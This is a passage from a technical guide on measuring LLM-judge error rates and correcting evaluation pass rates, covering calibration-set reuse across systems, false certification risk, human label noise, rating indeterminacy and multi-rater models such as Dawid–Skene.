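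*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) takes the range from the calibration set. The method computes a beta posterior for each rate from a uniform prior, keeps the 75% interval, and finds the maximum likelihood estimate of θ, TPR and TNR within those limits. The restriction adds some bias but lowers the variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when outputs were also grouped by the judge's confidence. However, a lower average error does not guarantee a limit on false certifications.

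### What the 5% guarantee assumes

*Noisy but Valid* claims in its abstract to control false certifications in finite samples, but its theorem only limits their rate to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, 1/√n0 and 1/√n1, with unspecified constants. With four labelled fails, 1/√n0 is 0.5, so the theorem alone does not guarantee a rate near 5%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may fail when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare.

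Suppose a calibration set has 500 passes and 5 fails, because the early version of the system it came from rarely failed. The failure limit is 10%, and the current version fails exactly 10% of the time, so it should not be certified. The judge has the same rates as before, a TNR of 0.80 and a TPR of 0.98, and rejects 9.8% of the current version's outputs.

The judge has a 33% chance of catching all five labelled fails. When it does, the estimated TNR is 1 and its variance term is zero, as with the Wald interval. The converted limit then rises from 9.8% to 11.8% and the threshold rises to about 10.7%, so the test almost always certifies the system. Overall, the test wrongly certifies the system about a third of the time instead of 5%.

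Having few labelled fails does less harm when the limit is low. At a limit of 1%, overestimating the TNR by 0.20 raises the converted limit by only 0.2 percentage points. With the same calibration set, the test would wrongly certify a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% in roughly 3% of cases, because the uncertainty from the labelled passes makes the test conservative.

Errors in the estimated false-rejection rate can also cause a wrong certification. Feng and colleagues present four calibration sets of 25 tweets each, chosen to show how the two tests can disagree. The classifier and the judge are the same in all four, but the estimated false-rejection rate is 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. With the 53% estimate, the test that uses the judge counted most rejections as false alarms and certified the classifier, even though its failure rate was 41% and the limit was 30%. The test that uses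 only the human labels correctly did not certify it.

A test that uses only human labels can be done exactly, and simply, with the binomial distribution. Suppose a random sample of 202 outputs contains 2 fails, and the limit is a 3% failure rate. At the 5% significance level, the system passes under the normal approximation but not under the exact binomial test, because a system that fails 3% of the time would produce two or fewer fails in 5.7% of such samples.

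Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement to the judge-based test. In the example where the judge caught all five labelled fails, the one-sided 95% lower limit for the TNR is 0.55. Using 0.55 instead of the estimate of 1 reduces the converted limit from 11.8% to 7.3%. The judge rejected 9.8% of the system's outputs, so the system is not certified.

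## Using measured rates on other systems and in comparisons

Human labels are expensive, so a team that has measured its judge's TPR and TNR on one system will want to reuse them for the next version or for a competitor's system. The correction formula still works if the judge accepts the same share of passes and rejects the same share of fails on the new outputs, even when the pass rate is different.

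A new system's outputs may pass more or less often but be about as easy to judge as before. But if its mistakes are easier or harder to spot, the spectrum effect will probably change the judge's rates too.

### When only the pass rate changes

Suppose the team uses the calibration set from the running example, 90 passes and 10 fails, for a weaker system with a true pass rate of 50%. If the judge's rates are still 0.90 and 0.80, it accepts 55% of the weaker system's outputs.

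| Method | Estimate (true pass rate 0.50) |
|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 0.50 |
| PPI | 0.62 |
| PPI++ | 0.78 |
| Human labels only | 0.90 |

The corrected estimate is right because it takes only the TPR and TNR from the old labels. PPI adds 0.07 to the raw pass rate because the judge was too harsh on average on the old system, but the judge is too lenient on average on the weaker system, which has more failing outputs for it to pass by mistake. PPI's bias is the gap between the two systems' true pass rates multiplied by 1 − J. For PPI++ the multiplier is 1 − λJ, which is larger here because PPI++ relies more on the old system's human pass share.

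Lee and colleagues simulated this situation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using their usual judge (TPR 0.9, TNR 0.7). They held the true pass rate of the judged-only set at 0.5 and varied that of the calibration set from 0.25 to 0.75. The corrected estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the two pass rates differed, by up to ten points according to the formula above. Because the simulation fixed the judge's rates in advance, it did not test whether real judges' rates stay the same.

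Setting λ to 1/J lets a team use PPI++ with another system's labels, but Fiedler proves that this turns PPI++ into the corrected estimate. The extra precision of PPI++ requires human labels from the system being measured.

### Evidence that the rates differ between systems

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven judges could choose between a correct answer and one with a planted error. On 245 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, but chose correctly only 59.2% of the time when the error was an omitted qualification. It would therefore probably have a lower TNR on a system that omits qualifications than on one that invents facts.

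In their 2022 work on translation and chatbot metrics, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues found that most of the trained metrics performed differently from one translation system to the next, so they estimated the TPR and TNR separately for each system. They expect a metric's performance to change in a new subject area too.

In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) later measured the effect on rankings by comparing scores from XCOMET, a leading translation metric, with expert ratings of 15 Chinese-to-English systems. The experts deducted points for errors, so ratings closer to zero are better. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average expert rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst. XCOMET ranked the worst system 12th instead of 15th.

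The gap between −5.2 and −10.2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a given score would correspond to worse translations from a worse system even if the metric treated every system alike, just as a judge's precision is lower when the pass rate is lower. The change in ranking is harder to explain that way. With pass/fail verdicts, a judge with the same rates on every system and a positive J would rank the systems correctly, apart from sampling error.

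Fiedler's MMLU-Pro study, which found a very low J for Gemma 3 12B in biology, measures the judge's two rates directly, using the answer key in place of human labels. It also covers maths and a second small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the rates for one judge, Gemma 4 31B.

| Subject | Model judged | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Maths | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
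| Biology | Gemma 3 12B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

In maths, the judge performed about equally well on both models. In biology, its J was 0.35 lower (95% interval 0.19 to 0.51) for Gemma 3.

The judge saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient. It could therefore reject a correct answer because the reasoning was thin, and this would count as a wrongly rejected pass. Some of the gap in biology may come from how fully each model wrote out its reasoning rather than from how well the judge knows biology. Either way, Qwen's rates give the wrong correction for Gemma 3.

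### Safety judges

Safety evaluators often apply one judge to many models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on four models' replies to harmful requests. Most of the requests were disguised to get past the models' refusals. For each combination of model and attack type, the study used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Accuracy on such a sample is the average of the TPR and TNR, so J = 2 × accuracy − 1.

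One judge judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to undisguised requests correctly and 58% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's, which implies a J of −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. The judge did slightly worse than chance on Llama and slightly better on Gemma, so its rates on one model would not predict its rates on the other.

These figures do not measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary traffic, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That filter removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would accept. The variation between models is more informative than the low overall accuracy, although the filter may have removed different kinds of reply from each model.

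A system's writing style can affect a safety judge's TPR. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge accepted 271 of the 314 safe responses and rejected 183 of the 186 unsafe ones, giving a TPR of 0.86 and a TNR of 0.98. All 43 wrongly rejected responses began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. The judge's TPR would probably be higher on a model that refuses in one sentence and lower on one that always adds an explanation.

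A judge's error rates also depend on its prompt. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests how well judges assess whether responses respect human rights. One judge, Fanar, missed about 20 violations for every false alarm with one prompt and 14 with another, but only about five when the prompt included worked examples. A team that edits its judge's prompt therefore needs to run the judge on the calibration set again, but it can reuse the human labels because the responses being judged are the same.

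### How a mismatch becomes bias

Suppose a team corrects a system's raw pass rate with borrowed rates, TPR* and TNR*, when the judge's actual rates on that system are TPR and TNR. Under the borrowed rates, a true pass rate of θ should produce a raw pass rate of θ × TPR* + (1 − θ)(1 − TNR*). The actual raw pass rate is θ × TPR + (1 − θ)(1 − TNR). The correction divides the difference between them by the borrowed J*, which gives the bias:

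bias = [θ(TPR − TPR*) − (1 − θ)(TNR − TNR*)] / J*

Suppose a new version of the example system has the same true pass rate, 0.857, but its fails are subtler, so the judge's TNR falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The judge now accepts 82.9% of outputs, and correcting that figure with the old rates gives 0.898, four points too high. If the TPR had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 instead, the estimate would be 0.735, 12 points too low. The smaller change in TPR causes the larger error because most of the outputs are passes.

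More labels from the old system would not help. They would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Biology shows the effect on real data. With the rates measured on Qwen, the formula predicts a bias of −0.28 for Gemma 3:

[0.766 × (0.746 − 0.975) − 0.234 × (0.435 − 0.553)] / 0.528 = −0.28

The actual error was −0.35, since the corrected estimate was 0.417 and Gemma 3's true accuracy was 0.766. The remainder is sampling error.

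### Comparing two systems from posterior draws

When each system has its own calibration set, the team can run the random-draw procedure for both, using each system's own posteriors, and subtract B's corrected pass rate from A's in every repetition. The percentiles of these differences give an interval for the difference in pass rates, and the share of differences above zero is the probability that A is better.

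Von Däniken and colleagues call a difference significant if this probability is above 0.975 or below 0.025.

If both systems use the same calibration set, the team should draw the TPR and TNR once per repetition and use them for both systems. An overestimate of the TPR lowers both corrected pass rates, so their errors are dependent and partly cancel. The TNR in the numerator cancels completely:

θ(A) − θ(B) = [p(A) − p(B)] / J

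Suppose the example judge accepts 80% of 10,000 outputs from A and 76% of 10,000 from B. The estimated difference is 0.04 / 0.70, or 5.7 points. Fiedler's variance formula gives a standard error of about 1.4 points when both systems share the same measured rates. Drawing the rates separately for each system would wrongly give about 7 points.

The small standard error holds only if the judge has the same rates on both systems. If both systems had a true pass rate of 80% but the judge's TPR were five percentage points higher on A, the judge would accept four percentage points more of A's outputs. The team would see the same data and conclude that A was clearly better.

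As long as J is positive, shared calibration can't change which system scores higher, because the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw one. The corrected difference is also larger in magnitude, so if the judge scores the wrong system higher, the correction exaggerates the mistake.

When both systems answer the same inputs, the comparison should keep each pair of outputs together, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. The team can count how often the judge accepted both outputs, only A's, only B's or neither. It can then draw the four shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories, instead of drawing each system's raw pass rate separately.

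Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, use Dirichlet samples for comparisons that can end in a win, a tie or a loss. They tested automated metrics on chatbots, summaries and translations. Without a correction, the metrics' results matched the human evaluation for only about half of the system pairs, and reversed a significant human preference for 7% to 19% of them.

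Their method removed the reversals. It collects human labels in batches and stops as soon as a pair of systems differs significantly. But the metrics' error rates were different for every pair of systems, so each pair needed its own labels. As a result, using metrics only reduced the average share of available human labels the method used from 43% to 40%.

In translation, 35% of all system pairs differed significantly according to the method but not according to the full human evaluation. Deriu and colleagues attribute such cases to the extra data from the metrics, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was also 35% without a metric. Testing again after every batch probably contributed, because it gives chance differences more opportunities to look significant.

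### A confident result in the wrong direction

Fiedler first studied shared calibration in simulations where one model's true accuracy was five points higher than the other's. The judge's J was 0.3 for the weaker model and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 for the stronger one. The bias of the shared-calibration estimate grew with the gap in J. At a gap of 0.3, the estimate was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++, which used labels from each model, had coverage close to 95% at every gap.

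The biology questions from MMLU-Pro gave a worse result. Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, so the true difference was +0.048 in Gemma 3's favour. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.115 | −0.165 to −0.063 |
| Corrected, rates from Qwen only | −0.218 | −0.341 to −0.117 |
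| Corrected, rates from each model | −0.066 | −0.641 to +0.346 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as Qwen only | +0.137 | +0.042 to +0.224 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +0.133 | +0.082 to +0.185 |

The shared-calibration estimate has the wrong sign, and its whole interval is below zero. It is nearly twice the raw difference, because it is that difference divided by Qwen's J of 0.53. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimate was even further off, at −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194). Using each model's own rates avoids this false confidence, but J is so low for Gemma 3 that the interval is too wide to be useful.

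PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and with twice as many labels its interval excluded the true value. Much of this is explained by an unlucky split of the questions. The reported rates imply that Gemma 3 was right on about 193 of the 239 calibration questions and Qwen on 163, a lead of nearly 13 points, compared with five points on the test questions. When the judge is weak, PPI++ estimates stay close to the human labels, which in this case happened to exaggerate Gemma 3's lead.

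### Checking whether the rates match

Fiedler proposes two checks before sharing a calibration set: estimate J for each system, and estimate the difference in J, both with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the team should not share the rates. If it includes zero, sharing may still be wrong, as these three comparisons of Gemma 3 with Qwen show (intervals in brackets):

| | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 31B | Engineering, Mistral Large |
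|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in J | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.04) |
| Difference in TPR | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.02) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.16) |
| Difference in TNR | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.07) | +0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) | −0.16 (−0.25 to −0.07) |
| True difference in accuracy | +0.003 | +0.003 | +0.012 |
| Shared-calibration estimate | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | +0.208 (0.122 to 0.319) |

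All three intervals for the difference in J include zero, yet all three estimates are wrong despite appearing precise. J is a poor summary for this purpose because a rise in the TPR can offset a fall in the TNR. If the example judge were five points more lenient on a new system, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.75, J would still be 0.70, but the corrected estimate would be seven points too high. Checking the two rates separately would have revealed a problem in the first and third comparisons, but not in the second.

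With few labels, an interval for the difference in J will usually include zero, whatever the true difference. If two systems each had 90 labelled passes and 10 labelled fails, and the judge's rates were close to those in the example, the interval would extend about 0.36 on either side of the estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, the team would need about 390 passes and 390 fails from each system. At a 14% fail rate, that means labelling around 2,700 random outputs per system, which is more than enough to compare the systems without a judge.

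*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a safety judge as equally reliable on English, Chinese and mixed-language prompts, based on one annotator's labels for 75, 55 and 55 responses, respectively. Even if half the responses in each group were unsafe, and the judge were right on about 90% of both the safe and the unsafe ones, the margin of error for the difference in TPR between the Chinese and mixed-language groups would be about 16 percentage points.

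It is more useful to calculate how large the bias could be given the labels. With 90 passes and 10 fails from each system, the margin of error is about 9 points for the difference in TPR and 35 points for the difference in TNR. Putting both into the bias formula gives a margin of about 13 points for the bias in the example system's pass rate. A team that uses the same rates for both systems with this few labels can't rule out an error of that size, even if the observed rates are identical.

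If the rates depend on something the team can observe without human labels, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's pass rate and then combining the results. This corrects for a change in the mix of lengths, but each group needs its own labelled passes and fails. The method can't correct for a change from obvious to subtle mistakes, because only a human label shows which outputs are mistakes.

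When the budget is limited, it is safer to label a random sample from each new system. For a system like the one in the example, 100 labels give an estimate of the pass rate with a standard error of about 3.5 points, without any assumption about the judge. PPI++ can then use the judge's verdicts to reduce that error. Old labels are still useful for choosing between judges or prompts, and for deciding whether a judge is accurate enough to run on the new system.

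## When the human labels are themselves wrong or divided

The calculations so far assume the human labels are correct. Suppose instead that a system produces 900 true passes and 100 true fails, the judge is right about all 1,000, and people mislabel a random 5% of each class.

| | People label pass | People label fail |
|---|---|---|
| True passes (judge accepts all) | 855 | 45 |
| True fails (judge rejects all) | 5 | 95 |
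| Total | 860 | 140 |

Suppose a judge's true TPR and TNR are both 1, and people mislabel 5% of 900 passes and 5% of 100 fails. The judge rejects only 95 of the 140 items labelled as fails, because the other 45 are mislabelled passes, so its TNR appears to be 0.68. It accepts 855 of the 860 items labelled as passes, so its TPR appears to be 0.99. The TNR estimate is further off because 45 mislabelled passes are a large addition to a class of 100 fails.

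More labels make the team more confident in the wrong figure. The 95% beta interval for the TNR runs from about 0.60 to 0.75 with 1,000 labels, and from 0.65 to 0.70 with 10,000. The damage grows as fails become rarer, as the apparent rates of a perfect judge show:

| True pass rate | Apparent TPR | Apparent TNR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
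| 99% | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Choi and colleagues point out that rates calculated this way measure agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. The correction formula therefore estimates the share of outputs that annotators would pass, here 86%. The perfect judge's raw score of 90% was correct, so the correction makes the estimate worse. PPI and PPI++ also converge on 86%.

Reusing the rates on another system can produce a much larger error. If the perfect judge accepts 50% of a weaker system's outputs, the correction gives (0.50 + 0.68 − 1) / 0.67, or about 0.27. The true pass rate is 0.50, and the same annotators would also have reported 0.50.

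The labels remain useful for choosing between judges. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the judges' mistakes, they multiply every judge's J by the same factor, here 0.67. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80 would appear to have a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.58. Its measured J would fall from 0.70 to 0.47, well below the perfect judge's measured J of 0.67.

### Mistakes and disagreements

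Some wrong labels are slips that the annotator would correct on a second look. But careful people can also disagree after reading the same reply and criteria, for instance about whether a correct but curt answer is helpful. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on 100 answers to trivia questions. On 100 answers to ambiguous questions, kappa was 0.75.

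Disagreement among labelers distorts the judge's measured rates much as labeling mistakes do. Suppose everyone would pass 800 of 1,000 outputs, everyone would fail 100, and 60% of people would pass each of the remaining 100. With one label per output, about 140 outputs get a fail label. A judge that always sides with the majority rejects only 100 of them, so its apparent TNR is 0.71. Rechecking the labels would not change this, because the labelers in the minority disagree with the majority rather than having made a mistake.

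When people disagree, the true pass rate also depends on how the team combines their judgments. It is 90% if the majority decides, 86% if the team averages the share of people who would pass each output, and 80% if an output fails whenever at least 40% of people object. The team has to choose one of these definitions before it can estimate the judge's accuracy.

### Rating indeterminacy

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies outputs for which more than one rating is reasonable. The paper's later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this condition rating indeterminacy. The paper separates three reasons human ratings vary: people interpret the task differently, make mistakes, and have to pick one option when they find several reasonable.

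Making raters choose one label hides how many of them would accept either. Suppose 100 people rate two replies as pass or fail. For the first reply, 60 people think only "pass" is reasonable and 40 think only "fail" is. For the second, 20 think only "pass" is reasonable and 80 would accept either label, but split evenly when they have to choose. Both replies get 60 passes and 40 fails. If people could mark every label they found reasonable, 40 would mark "fail" for the first reply and 80 would for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this difference can't be recovered from forced choices, even when nobody makes mistakes, unless the task has an option such as "either".

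This matters for choosing a judge because, when both labels seem reasonable, people might usually choose "pass" while a judge usually chooses "fail". In simulations with this pattern, a judge's agreement with the majority label poorly predicted whether it would make the same decisions as people. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full distributions of human and judge ratings if only forced choices are available.

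Mistakes in the ratings substantially distorted estimates of how common a property was. They had less effect on which judge came out best, even when 30% of ratings were wrong. That fits the calculation above, where label errors shrink every judge's J equally.

They also compared five judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people rated for toxicity. The dataset combines the answers "not toxic" and "hard to say", so they had to assume a probability β that a person who gave one of those answers would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often a judge's decision about a comment matched the one implied by the human ratings.

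| Assumed β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the highest majority agreement | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Best of the five judges | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The paper's headline result is that at a β of 0.3, the usual method of choosing by majority agreement gives a judge that is 34% worse than the best one. At 0.2 or below, it picks the best judge. An alternative based on the squared error between human and judge ratings did much worse at a β of 0, choosing a judge that matched people's decisions on only 6% of comments. The dataset doesn't contain the true β, so the study is better evidence for asking people which labels they find reasonable than for any particular agreement measure.

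### Several labels per output

If three people label each output and each is independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. The perfect judge's apparent TNR rises from 0.68 to 0.94. Labeling 1,000 outputs this way takes 3,000 labels, but asking a third person only when the first two disagree gives the same result with about 2,095.

Voting works less well on outputs that people disagree about. If 60% of people would pass an output, a majority vote of three labelers will still fail it 35% of the time. An expert who settles the disagreement adds one more opinion. The team should use the expert's label if it has decided that expert opinion defines a pass. Otherwise, it should keep the divided labels.

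### Correcting for known label errors

An adjudicated sample also shows how often ordinary labels are wrong. Choi and colleagues use those error rates to correct the labels the same way the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a judge. In the opening example, people pass 95% of the outputs the judge accepts and 5% of those it rejects. If people also pass 95% of true passes and 5% of true fails, the corrected share of true passes is (0.95 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 1 among accepted outputs and (0.05 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0 among rejected ones, which means the judge made no errors.

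The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes within each class. If the judge made the same mistakes as the annotators, the two would always agree, and the judge would look perfect despite being wrong about 5% of outputs. The formula would then put the share of passes among accepted outputs at 0.95 / 0.90, or 106%. This impossible result would show that the assumption had failed, but if they shared only some mistakes, the formula would give a plausible figure that overstates the judge's accuracy.

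Uncertainty about the annotators' error rates also limits how precise the corrected pass rate can be. With 100 randomly chosen adjudicated outputs, its standard error in the example is at least 2.4 points, however many ordinary labels the team adds. With 1,000 ordinary labels it is 2.7 points, only slightly better than the 3.0 points from the adjudicated labels alone. PPI++ reduces it to about 2.0 points with the same data by treating the ordinary labels as the judge's verdicts and the adjudicated ones as the human labels.

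Without adjudicated or repeated labels, the data cannot determine the true pass rate. If people label 86% of outputs as passes, the true rate could be 86% with no mistakes, 90% with 5% of each class mislabeled, or 95% with 10% of each class mislabeled.

### A beta distribution for each output

A team can also include the uncertainty in each label when estimating the judge's TPR and TNR. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* gives each output its own probability t of being a pass, with the distribution Beta(0.5 + pass votes, 0.5 + fail votes). Three pass votes out of three give t a mean of 0.875, and two out of three give 0.625. The judge accepts the output with probability t × TPR + (1 − t) × (1 − TNR), which is the raw pass rate formula applied to a single output. The TPR and TNR have uniform priors, and software samples them together with every t. A divided output therefore has less influence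 on the judge's rates than a unanimous one.

With about 100 annotated answers from each model on each dataset, this was enough to tell good automated judges from bad ones. The method is less suitable for measuring the rates when each output has only one vote. The mean is then 0.75 or 0.25, so the model initially gives every label a one-in-four chance of being wrong. For the running example's calibration set, with no other judge in the model, the most probable rates would be a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.63 instead of 0.90 and 0.80. A team with one vote per output should use a prior that reflects how often its annotators are wrong.

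### Estimating everyone's errors together

In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the true labels. A common version for pass/fail labels, which can include the judge as one of the raters, works like this:

1. Start with the majority label for each output.
2. Treat those labels as true and estimate the pass rate and each rater's TPR and TNR.
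3. Use the estimates to recalculate the probability that each output is a pass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each output by its probability, until the results settle.

In an example of step 3, a system has a 90% pass rate, the annotator is wrong 5% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80. If the annotator fails an output and the judge rejects it, the output has a 94% probability of being a true fail. If the annotator fails it but the judge accepts it, the probability is 32%.

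The method needs at least three raters. Three raters can produce eight combinations of pass and fail, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the true pass rate and each rater's accuracy in each of the two classes. One annotator and one judge are not enough, because two raters give only three numbers for five unknowns. The raters also have to be better than chance, because otherwise the data can't distinguish the correct solution from one with the two classes swapped. Their mistakes must also be independent within each class, or the model will count shared errors as evidence that the label is correct.

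*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to comparisons in which a rater can choose response A, response B or a tie. Its model includes a table of error rates for each person, assumed to stay the same across outputs, with a prior that favours correct answers. It also includes a position bias for each LLM judge, a tendency to prefer whichever response comes first.

Two features of the data collection make these quantities measurable. First, people can choose a tie. If they had to pick a winner, a 60–40 split would be compatible with any share of ties. Second, the judge evaluates every pair in both orders, because a strong preference and a strong position bias look the same when only one order is used. The log-odds that the judge prefers A are 2 × (preference + bias) when A comes first and 2 × (preference − bias) when A comes second. Adding the two and dividing by four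 gives the preference, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives the bias.

On 1,000 simulated comparisons, the model estimated a position bias of 0.01 for a judge designed to have none and 1.40 for a biased one. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test on SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries, which they converted into comparisons. They hid one person's test labels at a time and predicted them from the other people's labels, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, or both.

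| Evidence | Accuracy on 3 experts | Accuracy on 5 crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's labels | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdicts | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the judge moved the inferred truth towards the experts and away from the crowdworkers. The statistical model can't determine which group is right. It finds the pattern that best explains the ratings, so the answer depends on who is on the panel. A team should therefore decide whose opinion defines a pass before fitting such a model, and include some adjudicated labels to anchor it.

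### What 32 judges add

These models need several raters, and a team might use LLM judges because they are cheap. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested how much a panel of LLM judges contributes. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Thirty-two LLMs labelled 1,000 items from each of three tasks.

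For each item, the error was the difference between the share of judges that chose each label and the share of people who did. The 32 judges had the same average squared error as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people on the three tasks. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a set of 1,000 Civil Comments items, a different panel of 32 judges was equivalent to 1.5 people.

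The panel adds so little because its members make many of the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. A Dawid–Skene model that treated them as 32 independent raters would give more weight to their shared errors than to the annotators' labels. Having two or three more people label each output would measure human disagreement better than adding another dozen judges.

Using fewer human labels per item can make the judges' errors look more alike than they are. A small sample of labels has random error, and comparing every judge with the same sample adds that same error to each comparison. Li and colleagues measured the diversity of the judges' errors with all 100 labels per item, then again with fewer. On one task, the panel's diversity matched that of 4.2 people with all 100 labels, but only 3.4 with five.

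### Finding out who disagrees

The UK AI Security Institute takes a different approach, which doesn't treat any grader as the truth. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a Bayesian regression to human and judge scores together. For pass/fail labels, the log-odds of a pass would be a baseline plus an effect for each influence on the label:

| Question | Term in the regression |
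|---|---|
| Is the judge stricter than people? | Grader type |
| Is one annotator stricter than the others? | Individual grader, within grader type |
| Does the judge favour its own model's outputs? | Grader × system |
| Do graders split on particular outputs? | Grader × output |
| Does the judge favour long replies? | Response length |

The regression can help a team find the source of surplus fail labels. If they come from one strict annotator, training that annotator further may fix the problem. If all annotators disagree about the same few outputs, the criteria probably need rewriting. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a difference as negligible if its whole posterior interval lies within about 0.18 of zero on the log-odds scale. For a grader who passes 90% of outputs, a shift of that size would change the pass rate to about 88% or 92%.

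A judge can have a grader effect near zero and still be inaccurate, because its two kinds of error can cancel. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not what results it gives in real evaluations. *LLM judges on trial*, a short introduction from the UK AI Security Institute, links to open-source code for the models.

### More outputs or more labels per output

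With a fixed budget, every repeated label costs the team a new output. The best choice depends on whether a constant bias matters.

Label errors matter little when comparing two systems whose outputs people mislabel at the same rates, because the errors shrink the difference between the systems but don't reverse it. With 5% errors and pass rates near 90%, taking the majority of three labels per output would require about twice as many labels in total as labelling each output once, for the same power to detect a difference. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt that also supports labelling new items over relabelling when the budget is large, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons.

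When many labels are available, labelling each item several times gives a better estimate of the pass rate itself than labelling more items once. In the opening example, the estimate from single labels is four points too low on average, however many labels there are, while the estimate from majorities of three is 0.6 points too low. With 100 labels in total, the two plans have about the same typical error. With 1,000, the typical error is 4.1 points for single labels and 1.8 points for majorities of three.

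For estimating the TNR, second labels are most useful on outputs that a person has already labelled as fails, because these include the passes that were mislabelled. The table assumes a budget of 1,000 labels, the same 90% pass rate and 5% label error rate, and a judge with a true TNR of 0.80 and a true TPR of 0.90.

| Plan | Outputs labelled | Counted as fails | Expected TNR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
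| One label each | 1,000 | 140 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Three labels each, majority decides | 333 | 35 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| One label each, two more for every fail, majority decides | 781 | 77 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

Annotators who give the extra labels shouldn't see the earlier label or the judge's verdict, since either could sway them. Rechecking only the outputs where the judge and the annotator disagree may save work, but it leaves every mistake they share in place, so the remaining label errors all make the judge look more accurate than it is.

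To learn what most people would say about an output that divides raters, a team needs more labels for that output. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, the decision based on one rating differed from the full population's on 30% of items. Going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. They kept the number of items fixed, so the three-rating design used three times as many ratings. That result supports spending more on labels, but doesn't show that a team with a fixed budget should label a third as many outputs three times each.
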